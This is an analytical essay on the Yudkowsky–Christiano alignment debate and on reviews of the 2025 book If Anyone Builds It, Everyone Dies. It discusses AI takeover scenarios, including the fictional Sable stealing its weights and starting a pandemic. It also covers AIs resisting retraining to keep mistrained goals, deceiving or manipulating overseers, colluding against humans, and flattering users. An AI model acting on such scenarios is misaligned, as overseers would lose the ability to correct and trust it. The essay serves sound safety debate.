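Most of Quintin Pope's objections to Yudkowsky's list came from a single theory of how minds learn. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of intelligent agents, named three issues behind Christiano's 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. She did so in a December 2023 review, posted as a comment under Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. The first issue is takeoff speed. The second is people's attitude to prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI by improving and testing methods that work on today's kind of machine learning. The third, which she called "the metadebate", is a dispute about what kinds of argument people should listen to.

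Kosoy calls Christiano's camp "Prosers" and her own "Poets". Prosers tend to be optimistic, expect a slow takeoff and value experiments, while Poets tend to be pessimistic, expect a fast takeoff and want to solve problems in theory before they appear in real systems. She hoped the names were ridiculous enough to stop the two camps from becoming hostile tribes.

| Source | Christiano's disagreements | Main subjects |
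|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | Learning before the critical try, self-improvement, pivotal acts |
| Prosaic alignment | 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 24 | Whether existing plans could work, and whether Yudkowsky has answered them |
| What counts as a good argument | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 20, 22, 23, 26 | Overconfidence, intuition, track record |
| None given | 3, 16, 25, 27 | Hidden abilities, deception, persuasion, who could have written the list |

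The three sources cover 23 of the 27 disagreements, and five of those (9, 10, 13, 14 and 20) have two sources. For example, in disagreement 10 Christiano says both that sharp gains in capability are unlikely and that Yudkowsky is too confident that they will happen. A reader could easily accept the second claim and reject the first.

### Takeoff speed

In a slow takeoff, as Kosoy uses the term, each advance adds a little capability, spreads through the economy and reaches several developers before the next advance builds on it. In a fast takeoff, capability jumps, important advances have little economic effect before the jump, and a single AI ends up in control of everything.

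Christiano's five main disagreements about takeoff are mostly about the order of events. In disagreement 2 he rejects the story that one failure releases an AI that builds nanotechnology and overpowers everyone. He accepts that this would happen if someone were magically handed an extremely powerful unaligned AI. But he thinks that by the time an AI can overpower everyone that way, earlier systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research.

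Disagreement 4 is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. Christiano expects this to look like AIs doing ordinary research and development and gradually getting better at it, with no threshold where an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". To him, Yudkowsky seems to expect explosive self-improvement before AIs can make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment. Christiano adds that if Yudkowsky doesn't expect this, then Yudkowsky is wrong about which alignment problems are left for humans to solve.

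In disagreement 7 he expects the first helpful AIs to make small contributions, such as suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes, well before any AI can double the pace of AI research. Once AIs can double that pace, he expects them to speed up alignment research greatly too. He grants that this doesn't make the problem go away, but it undermines the argument that self-improvement quickly leads to lethally dangerous AI, because alignment research accelerates along with AI research.

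Disagreement 9, on training AI continuously as it improves, also assumes gradual progress. In disagreement 10, Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's arguments for sharp gains, including an analogy with the evolution of primates. He finds Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds even less plausible than his claims about speed.

One reason Kosoy thinks a fairly fast takeoff is plausible is that people seem to have several important algorithmic properties that current AI lacks. She expects that giving AI these properties will require breakthroughs, which would arrive in spurts. She deliberately didn't name the properties, so readers can't judge the claim. Because she thinks AI still needs these breakthroughs, she also expects powerful AI later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky does, which is one reason she is more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

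Her other reason is self-improvement. She thinks Christiano's key assumption is that there is nothing special about making an AI good at improving AI. She has theoretical models in which that ability arrives relatively early and immediately becomes the main force behind further progress. She also doubts the claim in disagreement 7 that alignment research will keep pace. Developers can train an AI on AI research if they can formally specify success, which may be much harder for alignment.

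### Smooth growth with a sudden bend

Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², where x is the level of capability and t is time. The speed of progress is therefore proportional to the square of the level already reached. The solution is a hyperbola, x = 1/(T − t), which rises smoothly but becomes infinite at time T. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, but here each takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes five years, the second takes two and a half and the third one and a quarter, so infinitely many fit into ten years.

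He had also described technological change using several smooth curves, one for each technology, with overall progress following whichever is highest. A new technology starts out worse than the old one and eventually overtakes it. Progress can suddenly speed up at that point, though its level doesn't jump. Kosoy combined the two ideas. Her first hyperbola represents AI that helps with AI research in mundane ways, such as better tools, and her second represents AI designed from the start for self-improvement.

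The two curves need different constants. If both followed dx/dt = x², they would have the same slope at the same height, so one could never overtake the other. Suppose instead that dx/dt = kx², where k measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. The numbers below are an invented example in which k is five times higher for the new approach.

| Year | Old approach (k = 0.1) | New approach (k = 0.5) | Best AI available |
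|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5.9 | 2.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At year 5, the best AI is no more capable than it was a moment earlier, but it is now improving five times as fast. This moves the explosion from year 10 to year 6, which leaves people one year instead of the five they expected.

Until year 5, anyone who tracked only the best AI would see what Christiano predicts. A smooth record therefore can't rule out Kosoy's scenario. But the model isn't evidence that the scenario is likely, because it assumes the disputed point, that a second approach with much stronger feedback exists. Christiano could also reply that researchers would probably notice the new approach while it was still behind.

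### Prosaic alignment

Even with a slow takeoff, people need something useful to do with the time. Kosoy thinks Christiano's answer is roughly prosaic alignment, and that Christiano is accusing Yudkowsky of never seriously engaging with it. She has several objections of her own.

One concern is that training can produce an agent with a goal nobody gave it, which researchers call mesa-optimization. Planning is useful for almost any task that developers reward, so training tends to favour systems that plan, whatever their goals. Kosoy thinks the danger grows as developers rely more on brute force and less on understanding how agents work. The concern is close to Yudkowsky's item 16, and Christiano accepts much of it in his agreement 15, so the two sides disagree here mainly about whether trial and error can fix the problem.

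Her second objection is to factored cognition, a family of proposals in which an AI breaks its work into small steps and people check each one separately. A person who sees only a little at a time is harder to manipulate. Kosoy replies that a little may be enough to manipulate someone, and that the AI could attack the computer it runs on instead. She also doubts that most reasoning can be divided into small steps. Formal proofs can be, because each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, but a long informal argument may develop its own concepts as it goes, and nobody can learn those from one small piece. She thinks Christiano is repeating a mistake found in much of MIRI's own research, treating formal proof as a good model of thinking in general.

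The third objection is about the resources safe AI would need. Many prosaic proposals train an AI to imitate people, in the hope that a good imitation will be as safe as the people it copies. But a model trained to predict human text has to reproduce every detail, even whether the writer uses British or American spelling, and the training formula gives those details as much weight as the facts. An AI trained directly to give correct answers could ignore them, so it should need far fewer resources for the same job. Developers can close the gap by training the imitator further with rewards, as they already do, but then it no longer imitates a person and loses the safety that came with doing so. The more resources safe AI needs, the more people have to rely on governments to stop anyone from building the kind that needs less.

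All three arise because nobody understands why deep learning generalises as it does. Christiano agrees that the relevant questions are subtle and that researchers mostly don't know the answers. He expects them to learn a lot in advance, while Kosoy fears that they won't learn enough in time unless they stop.

She disagrees with Yudkowsky on some points. Like Christiano, she thinks checking work is easier than producing it, that MIRI's failure to formalise corrigibility proves little, and that Yudkowsky was wrong to treat his list as something nobody else could have written.

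### Yudkowsky's correction

Kosoy had called Yudkowsky a typical Poet. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't believe anyone can solve these problems on paper, or by adjusting AIs weak enough to be safe and hoping the results carry over to dangerous ones. He wants humanity to "back off and augment", which means to stop building AI, find ways to make people more intelligent, and let those people attempt alignment. Kosoy changed her description to "sort-of Poet".

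When she asked how augmented people would solve the problem, he said they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped "expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". He had some guesses but wouldn't share them, because any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder". Another commenter pointed out that even Kosoy, apparently a MIRI researcher for eight years, had misunderstood him, and wondered whether anyone had learned his approach from his writing.

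The correction shows a weakness in sorting people by their attitude to prosaic alignment. Kosoy and Yudkowsky both reject it but favor different alternatives, which Kosoy's follow-up, *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, lists separately. Her plan is to stop as much work on AI capabilities as possible, develop a mathematical theory of agents until it supports methods that people can trust, and then test those methods with as little risk as possible. She thinks making adults substantially more intelligent is harder than aligning AI, and that choosing embryos for intelligence would take too long. She also worries that large changes to the brain could alter people's values in ways that are hard to detect. Yudkowsky presumably thinks her theory will fail.

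### The DeepMind team's seven cruxes

Kosoy was explaining a dispute between two men. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* identifies seven questions behind the team's own most controversial items.

| The DeepMind team's crux | Nearest source in Kosoy's review | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| How powerful does a system or plan have to be to save the world? | Takeoff, through the pivotal act | Partial |
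| Is global cooperation so hard that AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work? | Takeoff, through the pivotal act | Slight |
| Will people know how capable their models are? | Prosaic alignment | Partial |
| Will capabilities increase smoothly? | Takeoff | Close |
| Will AI become useful for alignment or cooperation before it becomes good at advanced deception? | Takeoff and prosaic alignment | Close |
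| Is consequentialism (choosing actions by their results) a powerful attractor, and how hard is it to avoid? | Prosaic alignment, through unintended goals | Close |
| How much extra does an aligned AGI cost? | Prosaic alignment, through the cost of imitation | Close |

Eight DeepMind researchers comparing verdicts arrived at much the same technical questions as Kosoy did, which is decent evidence that those questions matter. The biggest substantive difference is that the DeepMind team made cooperation a separate question, and it was right to do so. Kosoy puts Christiano's disagreement 6 under takeoff, but much of it is about how governments would respond to a company that tried to seize power. A person could be certain of a slow takeoff and still not know whether countries will cooperate.

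Nothing on the team's list matches Kosoy's third source. The team derived its cruxes from items that divided its own members, and eight colleagues may well agree about what a good argument looks like. For the same reason, the list can't show where all eight disagreed with Yudkowsky.

The DeepMind cruxes are also easier to check. When Victoria Krakovna revisited them in her later review, she wrote that deception by AIs seemed to lag somewhat behind their usefulness for alignment work, such as writing critiques and safety tests, though she warned that this could change. Researchers had also made some progress on measuring what models can do, but she wasn't sure how well the capability tests worked.

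### Would settling takeoff settle the rest?

Kosoy says several other disagreements stem from the one about takeoff, and for some of them this is clearly right. The idea of a pivotal act makes sense if one developer's AI suddenly surpasses everything else, because whatever that AI does then decides the future. It makes much less sense if many developers advance together. Experiments on weaker AIs are also more useful if those AIs resemble the dangerous ones and exist for several years before them.

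Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AIs that may be misaligned, bases his estimate of takeover risk partly on the speed of takeoff. He objected in the comments under *The Problem* in August 2025 that MIRI had written as if superintelligence would arrive suddenly. He thought a window of about three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover look about three times less likely, because people could study those AIs, use them for research and perhaps use them as protection against stronger ones. He still put the chance of a takeover at about 35%.

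Yudkowsky answered that gradual progress still leaves a first critical try. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Whether it matures in a day or a decade, people have to learn to control it while it is small, and what they learn has to work the first time it is big enough to burn the city down. Shlegeris accepted that some risk would remain, but said this doesn't show that the lessons will probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia despite the new setting.

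Yudkowsky then supposed that 24 things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Researchers foresee 12 of them and stage another 6 on purpose, which leaves 6 surprises. If those defeat a third of the researchers' solutions, he said, everyone dies. Shlegeris didn't see why so many things would change together if progress was gradual. Another commenter thought two thirds of the safeguards should be plenty, provided that any one of them could catch the AI. Both objections are reasonable. Everyone had fixed takeoff speed for the sake of argument, and the dispute had moved to how well training carries over and whether safeguards fail together.

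The same thing happens elsewhere. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the 2025 book, denies that the book's core arguments need an intelligence explosion. In the fictional dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a pessimist makes Yudkowsky's point about gradual progress, and an optimist grants that the risk is real but asks why the pessimist is so sure it is high. A post called *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for explosive self-improvement) objects that Yudkowsky's dragon story still assumes a sudden change. This is partly true, but the change is in how much harm a failure does, which can jump at a particular moment even if capability rises smoothly.

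Kosoy reached a similar conclusion about alignment itself. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, she called her earlier treatment of the prosaic camp's overall approach too sloppy and imagined AIs that cooperate because they know people can stop them. In her scenario, people gradually hand over the economy until the AIs no longer need to cooperate, which could happen without a jump in their capabilities.

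"Takeoff speed" also covers more than one question. A commenter on Kosoy's review expected smooth progress until AI could do research unaided, then a jump to superintelligence within months, because AIs can work so much faster than people. The commenter agrees with Christiano about the years before that threshold and is closer to Yudkowsky about the months after it, so even very good evidence about those years would not settle how fast progress would be afterwards.

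Settling the question of takeoff would change many judgments about pivotal acts and the value of early experiments. It would also greatly change some people's estimates of the probability of doom, though it would probably not bring Yudkowsky's estimate close to Christiano's.

### Why the third source is different

Kosoy is quite sympathetic to Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky makes confident claims on thin arguments, and she called Yudkowsky's prediction about the Higgs boson "incredibly biased". But she thinks Prosers are often overconfident too, usually in the opposite direction, though Christiano less than most. She also thinks Christiano failed to answer one of Yudkowsky's better points, which is that if engineers overlook something important in a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to become very fuel-efficient. On this view, a good future is a narrow target, so uncertainty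 about AI should make people more worried.

Christiano, by contrast, sees the methods that researchers have yet to discover as a reason for hope, as disagreement 13 shows. He and Kosoy agree that nobody really understands how deep learning generalises, but this makes Christiano hopeful and Kosoy frightened. Going through more items would give them more unknowns to interpret in the same two ways.

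Part of this conflict does come down to an ordinary crux, which is how much people can learn before the critical try. Unknown flaws are far more dangerous in a rocket that engineers have to launch once than in one they can crash and redesign. Knowing how much they could learn beforehand would help people decide which comparison to use.

The remaining disagreements are harder to resolve because they concern what would count as an answer. Christiano wants explicit arguments or successful predictions, while Yudkowsky relies heavily on intuition. Barnett and colleagues called the case for doom unfalsifiable, and a commenter on their essay objected to counting only empirical evidence. When two people who differ in this way discuss item 16 or item 21, one will ask for an experiment and the other will say that no experiment on a weak AI can settle the matter. Their verdict on each item depends on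 the standard they disagree about. Kosoy would also put the burden of proof on the developers, rather than ask others to prove that the developers' plans will fail. She imagines a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to direct the blast away from Earth, using a theory it doesn't understand.

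## Reviews of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for people who had never read the 2022 list, and they didn't number its claims. The argument comes down to four steps:

1. Developers grow an AI instead of designing it, so they don't understand what they have made.
2. The AI ends up with goals of its own, and these aren't the ones its developers intended.
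3. A superintelligence with such goals would defeat humanity, and everyone would die.
4. Governments therefore have to stop everyone from building one.

Kraus explains in his Lawfare review that engineers build a large language model by running a fairly simple procedure over trillions of words for months, adjusting billions of numbers. Those numbers determine how the model behaves, but nobody can work out its behaviour by looking at 500 billion of them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't predict its behaviour from its DNA.

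Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "want" loosely. A chess program defends its pieces and lays traps, so they say it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything. Training rewards an AI for succeeding, and they expect this to produce wants in the same sense. To argue that these won't be the wants its makers intended, they return to Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, this time using ice cream and zero-calorie sweeteners. They also imagine a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to delight users so that they keep paying. Once Mink is powerful, it might discover that strings of gibberish satisfy it more than any delighted user could, much as a sweetener can satisfy a taste that evolved for berries.

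For step 3, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to an 1825 cavalry regiment fighting a modern army. They spend three chapters on a story in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. They argue that such an AI wouldn't have to hate people to kill them. It might want the oxygen in the atmosphere for something else, or produce so much waste heat that nobody survived.

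To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which an international authority would monitor any cluster of more than eight of 2024's best AI chips. The treaty would ban publishing research on more efficient AI, and countries would, as a last resort, bomb data centres that broke the rules.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* limits its thesis to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI, a condition the title leaves out.

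### How reviewers divided the argument

In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper counted five premises in the book's case and thought the authors had barely argued for two of them. *IABIED Book Review*, a long post on LessWrong, divided the case into four claims. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who had argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff that August, concentrated on a single missing step in the book's argument.

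| Reviewer | The argument as the reviewer divides it |
|---|---|
| Kraus | Three unsettled questions: How hard is alignment? Would a misaligned AI actually succeed in overthrowing humanity? What will happen before the first superhuman AI? |
| Piper | Three explicit premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that does so, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Two implicit ones: nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals, and it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. |
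| *IABIED Book Review* | Four claims: general intelligence is extremely powerful, superintelligence will probably arrive this century, aligning it is extremely difficult, and a misaligned one would cause human extinction, which would be bad. |
| Shlegeris | An explicit claim about building superintelligence in a world like today's, and an unstated claim that later changes in the world won't matter. |

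These choices partly determined the verdicts. *IABIED Book Review*, posted on LessWrong, took three of the four claims as given because no good counterarguments to them had turned up, and examined only whether alignment is difficult. One of the three is that a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction. Kraus lists that claim among his unsettled questions, but someone who read only the LessWrong review would think that no serious critic doubted it.

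The four claims also don't cover the period between now and the first superintelligence, so Shlegeris's main objection doesn't fit naturally under any of them. One commenter praised the review but wished it had included Shlegeris's criticisms.

The same reviewer sorted opinion about AI into four camps. Sceptics doubt that superintelligence is possible or dangerous, optimists think alignment is easy enough not to worry about, a third camp agrees with the book, and "successionists" don't mind if AI replaces humanity. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% fits none of these camps, yet most of the book's informed reviewers hold roughly that kind of view.

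### Would its goals be the wrong ones?

Kraus doubts that evolution is a good guide to AI training, because no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress, add clever test cases and change course. Evolution also didn't have to sell a useful product or comply with European law. The LessWrong reviewer adds an argument from Barnett and colleagues that natural selection can only change genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Training directly adjusts every number in the network, so Barnett and colleagues think developers can shape an AI's motives much more precisely than natural selection could shape an animal's.

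The reviewer then noticed one way in which current training does resemble evolution. When developers train a model on human preferences, they often first train a separate system to predict those preferences, then use it to reward the model. Genes similarly build a reward system in the brain, which then shapes what a person learns to like. The comparison is fair, but developers can replace their reward system partway through training if they dislike the results, which is roughly Kraus's point.

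Rob Bensinger answers the objection for MIRI in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He points out that the book discusses the differences between evolution and machine learning, and he restates the argument without evolution. Training an AI to succeed produces a jumble of drives that happen to give good results together. Today's AIs already show signs of this, and developers patch the symptoms without understanding the causes. For example, they train a model to behave, but its safeguards break as soon as a user switches to Portuguese.

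A critic who shows that evolution is a poor comparison still has to answer Bensinger's evidence, which is good reason to think that current methods are unreliable. It is much weaker evidence that the failures will be lethal, since a badly trained AI could also be useless or merely annoying.

The LessWrong reviewer thought the book had missed some better evidence. In 2022, researchers trained an AI to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same rewards in training, so the AI could not have learned from the rewards which one its developers meant.

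Developers can fix this by putting the coin in random places during training. The reviewer still worries because a more capable AI with the wrong goal would have an incentive to avoid retraining, which would interfere with that goal. In CoinRun, the developers discovered the mistake while the AI was harmless. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers would discover such mistakes in time, as it was with Yudkowsky's items 10 to 15.

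A commenter proposed a more troubling explanation of why AIs learn the wrong goals. The commenter argued that in realistic training, the right goal and a wrong one rarely score equally well. The data contains many small effects that nobody knows about, and a strange goal often scores slightly better than the intended one. For instance, companies that trained chatbots on human ratings found that they had rewarded agreeableness over sincerity. If this is right, more varied training data may not help much, because developers would be unknowingly rewarding the AI for learning the wrong goal.

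Some of the reviewer's other material is less relevant to the book. One argument supposedly central to the case is that human values are a tiny target among all possible goals, so training is very unlikely to hit them. The reviewer responds by citing *Counting arguments provide no evidence of AI doom*. *Counting arguments* applies the same reasoning to curves. Infinitely many complicated curves pass through any set of data points, and almost all of them predict new points terribly. By this logic, large neural networks should hardly ever predict well, but they do predict well because training doesn't pick a solution at random.

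That is a good reply to anyone who simply counts possible goals. But the reviewer illustrates the fragility of values with a passage from Yudkowsky's much older essay *Value is Fragile*, and Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky saying that the book doesn't rely heavily on that idea. Yudkowsky thinks current methods are too crude to produce an AI that shares almost all human values and lacks only one or two. Refuting the counting argument doesn't address his concern that a goal can look right in training but be best satisfied by something very different once the AI has more options.

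Critics also point to how well chatbots already behave. Piper observed that she can ask an AI for two plus two and get four every time, so developers can evidently train some things reliably. But she noted that chatbots have also discouraged suicidal people from seeking help, which no company wanted. Reading the book did not resolve her uncertainty about whether people could shape an AI's wants so that it doesn't kill them. The LessWrong reviewer found the good behaviour of current models compelling but thought superintelligence might be vastly harder to align, and slightly favoured the authors' position.

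The book's other main reason for thinking alignment is difficult is that it resembles three unforgiving kinds of engineering. Nobody can repair a space probe after launch, a nuclear reaction can escalate faster than its operators can respond, and computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker. The LessWrong reviewer cites a critic who thinks neural networks are unlike any of these. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a network often hardly affects its performance, whereas swapping two parts of a rocket would destroy it.

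Kraus makes a simpler objection to the online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some historical comparisons make alignment look easier and then list ways in which superintelligence is worse than nuclear weapons. He replies that the list is just another comparison, and that one could equally say that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives while superintelligence so far descends from fairly harmless chat assistants. He is right that comparisons can't settle how hard alignment is. The rocket example doesn't settle it either, because a network that tolerates accidental damage may still have flaws that an intelligent adversary can find.

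### Would it kill everyone?

Piper accepts that it could. She thinks a superintelligence would see through human plans to contain it as easily as she sees through her children's. A child who has taken the superglue doesn't realise that the puddle on the floor and the glue on his hands give him away. Even if security experts designed a perfect containment plan, she doubts anyone would follow it, since people already run AI-written code without reading it.

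Parents do sometimes get outwitted, but her comparison has one advantage over the book's cavalry regiment because it concerns planning ability rather than weapons. It also assumes that the AI has long-term plans of its own. She thinks most intelligent disagreement with the book is about that assumption, because people who aren't worried usually imagine a much better ChatGPT rather than a rival they will have to outsmart.

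She guesses that companies will build AIs that are superintelligent in some respects but far from generally so. She describes this as accepting the book's title but betting that nobody will manage to build "it". Accepting the title fits poorly with her uncertainty about alignment, since the title would be false if someone could build a superintelligence that wanted people to live.

Kraus argues that intelligence isn't the same as power. He points to places in the book's Sable story where people could have stopped the AI. Its developers could have taken it more seriously when Sable began thinking in a language they couldn't interpret. Better security could have kept it from stealing its own weights, and better-guarded laboratories might have prevented the pandemic. Cheap AI monitors could also check everything a more powerful AI writes for signs of malice.

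Yudkowsky and Soares present the fictional Sable story as one example of a takeover. It can't show that a takeover would succeed, but a real AI could take a different route, so fixing the holes in the story doesn't show that a takeover would fail. Kraus's stronger point is that billions of other capable AIs may exist by then, and some could help people resist. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody will know how to keep those AIs on humanity's side, so they may cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus thinks people might align them well enough to prevent that. His answer to the second question therefore depends on his answer to the first, which is how hard alignment is.

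Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, accepts that an AI's goals will probably differ from ours but doesn't think the book explains why this would end in extermination. He argues that humans dominate other animals but haven't wiped out monkeys, even though doing so might serve human aims better. A commenter replied that more than half of primate species are endangered because people have generally preferred timber and farmland to monkeys, and pointed to a page of the book's supplement about why people still have horses.

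The monkey example supports the book's argument more than it undermines it. Most people bear monkeys no ill will, and a few work hard to protect them, but many species are endangered anyway. Hashim can still reply that endangered species aren't extinct, and that "everyone dies" is a stronger claim than "most people lose most of what they have". Yudkowsky and Soares address the objection in their fifth chapter. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* refers readers back to the book on whether an AI would keep humans as trading partners and why it wouldn't leave them alone.

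### What would happen before superintelligence?

Shlegeris thinks the first two parts of the book are the best available introduction to the danger, but he isn't persuaded of its thesis. He objects that the authors switch between the version with the condition about current techniques and the bare claim in the title. He is fairly sympathetic to the first. To get from there to the second, he says, they need an argument like this:

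- If someone built a superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
- The real thing may come decades later, after people have lived with fairly powerful AIs for some time and researchers have much more experience.
- These differences won't change the outcome.
- Therefore everyone will die.

Shlegeris rejects the third line and says the book contains almost nothing about it. The authors wouldn't need it if they claimed that superintelligence will arrive very soon, before much has changed, but they decline to predict when it will arrive. He imagines that in the years before superintelligence, researchers will be used to AIs doing harmful things that nobody intended, and there will be many chances to reduce the risk. This is the most useful objection in the reviews, because it shows that someone can accept almost everything the authors say about current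 AI and still reject their conclusion.

The philosopher Will MacAskill objected to the same gap in a short Twitter review that had over 100,000 views. In the passages that Bensinger quotes, MacAskill says the right question is whether humans can align an AI a little weaker than AGI, rather than a strong superintelligence. That AI can then help them align AGI, which can help with the next system, and so on. He also thinks that an imperfectly aligned AI might be safe to live with if it disliked risk, because it would prefer a guaranteed salary to a gamble on taking over the world.

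Bensinger answers that refusing to take over can also be risky for an AI, since people might build another AI that threatens it. On the gradual approach, he uses a general who gets only one new soldier a day to make the same point Yudkowsky made with a growing dragon. Tests on a general who can't yet win a coup don't reliably show what he will do when he can. Bensinger also says that slower progress would be better only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one.

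The analogies of the general and the dragon show only that some risk would remain. The cliff analogy assumes that the shorter fall is fatal, which is what critics like MacAskill doubt.

Bensinger also deals briefly with the hope that AIs will do much of the alignment research. He lists four things that slightly superhuman AIs might do if asked for help: admit that they are stumped, work against their developers, confidently lead people in the wrong direction, or visibly get nowhere. He doesn't include an AI that is honest and moderately useful, which is what the critics hope for. Yudkowsky and Soares do give reasons for leaving it out, arguing in the book that an AI clever enough to discover alignment techniques by itself would be too dangerous to trust, and in the supplement that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus finds the last claim rather bold, and thinks it is hard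 to rule out an AI that has useful ideas and reliably doesn't kill people.

His third question is about the rest of the world. In the Sable story, hundreds of companies get an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important open problem in mathematics, with no real safety testing. The world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Kraus thinks society will probably have seen lost jobs, scams and other visible harms long before then, and will be more alarmed. The authors reply in the supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". He fairly objects that this claim would need a book of its own, though his own confidence in public alarm needs just as much support.

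### Rejecting the argument whole

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, concedes much less than the other reviews. The book defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, but the reviewer argues that these are separate abilities. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without being able to clear it. The reviewer concludes that by including steering in the definition, the book assumes what it needs to prove, which is that any superintelligence will try to shape the world.

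Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's supplement that prediction sometimes requires steering. For instance, an AI might have to run experiments to predict how the physical world behaves. The reviewer answers that a system that can't run experiments will simply make worse predictions, and that a weather model that could run them still wouldn't control the weather.

This is a reasonable criticism of the definition, but the book also argues that training for success produces wants, and that argument doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence. The reviewer answers that language models only predict, and that when companies turn them into agents, the parts that set goals and make plans are traditional software that people can read. This is a poor description of how developers now build agents. They increasingly train the model itself on long tasks and reward it for completing them, so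 much of the planning happens inside the model, which nobody can read.

The reviewer also argues that markets have made people richer even though nobody designed them or fully understands them. The reviewer adds that a superintelligence would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that no amount of computing power can predict exactly. That limit is real, but an AI would only have to predict better than its human opponents, who face it too. The comparison with markets is also less comforting than it looks, since markets consist largely of people who want to stay alive.

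Finally, the reviewer calls the proposed treaty "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and says it would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. This objection doesn't refute steps 1 to 3, because the treaty could be intolerable even if the danger is real.

### How these reviews differ from the 2022 replies

Seven reviewers have appeared so far. Six of them accept that the risk is serious.

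| Reviewer | What the reviewer mainly doubts | View on stopping development |
|---|---|---|
| Kraus | That anyone can be nearly certain about his three questions | Thinks milder rules could also help |
| Piper | That people can't wait for more evidence | Wants governments to forbid superintelligence |
| *IABIED Book Review* | That alignment is as hard as the authors say | Suggests international cooperation and red lines |
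| Shlegeris | That nothing before superintelligence will change the outcome | Prefers smaller measures |
| MacAskill | The same, and that imperfect alignment is fatal | Wants the option to slow down, not a ban now |
| Hashim | That strange goals lead to extermination | Agrees that people must stop at some point, but finds the proposals draconian |
| Reason's reviewer | That intelligence brings goals with it | Rejects it as authoritarian |

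Five of those six either reject the near-certainty of disaster or say that the authors haven't justified it. The LessWrong reviewer leans towards agreeing with the book but isn't sure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had commented on all 43 items in 2022, agrees with the authors more than any of the six do. In his own *Book Review*, he agrees with the book except that he would add "probably" before "dies".

These reviews aren't a random sample, and several of the reviewers had followed the debate for years. Still, their responses resemble those of Christiano and the DeepMind team in 2022, who also agreed that much of the danger was real but disputed how confident anyone should be.

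The 2022 replies were much more technical than these reviews. Christiano could argue about whether one AI would make a secret deal with another because his readers already knew why it mattered. Kraus and Piper first had to explain what a superintelligence is, and most reviewers ended up with one to three objections. A LessWrong commenter found the counterarguments unpersuasive, often, the commenter said, because of further replies that the book leaves out or treats too briefly. Some of those replies are in the supplement. According to MIRI's *Resources for Introduction*, the book covers the entire core argument by itself, but Piper checked the online notes for missing steps. She usually found them there, but she expected hardly anyone else to look.

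This makes the 2025 argument harder to answer fairly. Critics of the 2022 list could quote the item they disputed, but a critic who finds an objection missing from the book can't conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore it, because they may address it in the supplement.

Reviewers also judged the writing, because the book was meant to persuade the public. Hashim thought style was a bigger problem than content, and called the prose smug and painful to read. Shlegeris liked the writing throughout. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but much less coherent. In 2022 people had complained about Yudkowsky's tone mainly because it discouraged them from replying. By 2025 they complained that it would put off the voters and politicians MIRI needed. Neither complaint affects whether the four steps are true.

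Policy became much more important. MacAskill described failing to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety. This person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and considered that a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill suspected that an earlier article by Yudkowsky was partly to blame. He prefers to pursue many smaller measures at once, and thinks a takeover risk somewhere between 1% and 40% is enough to justify them.

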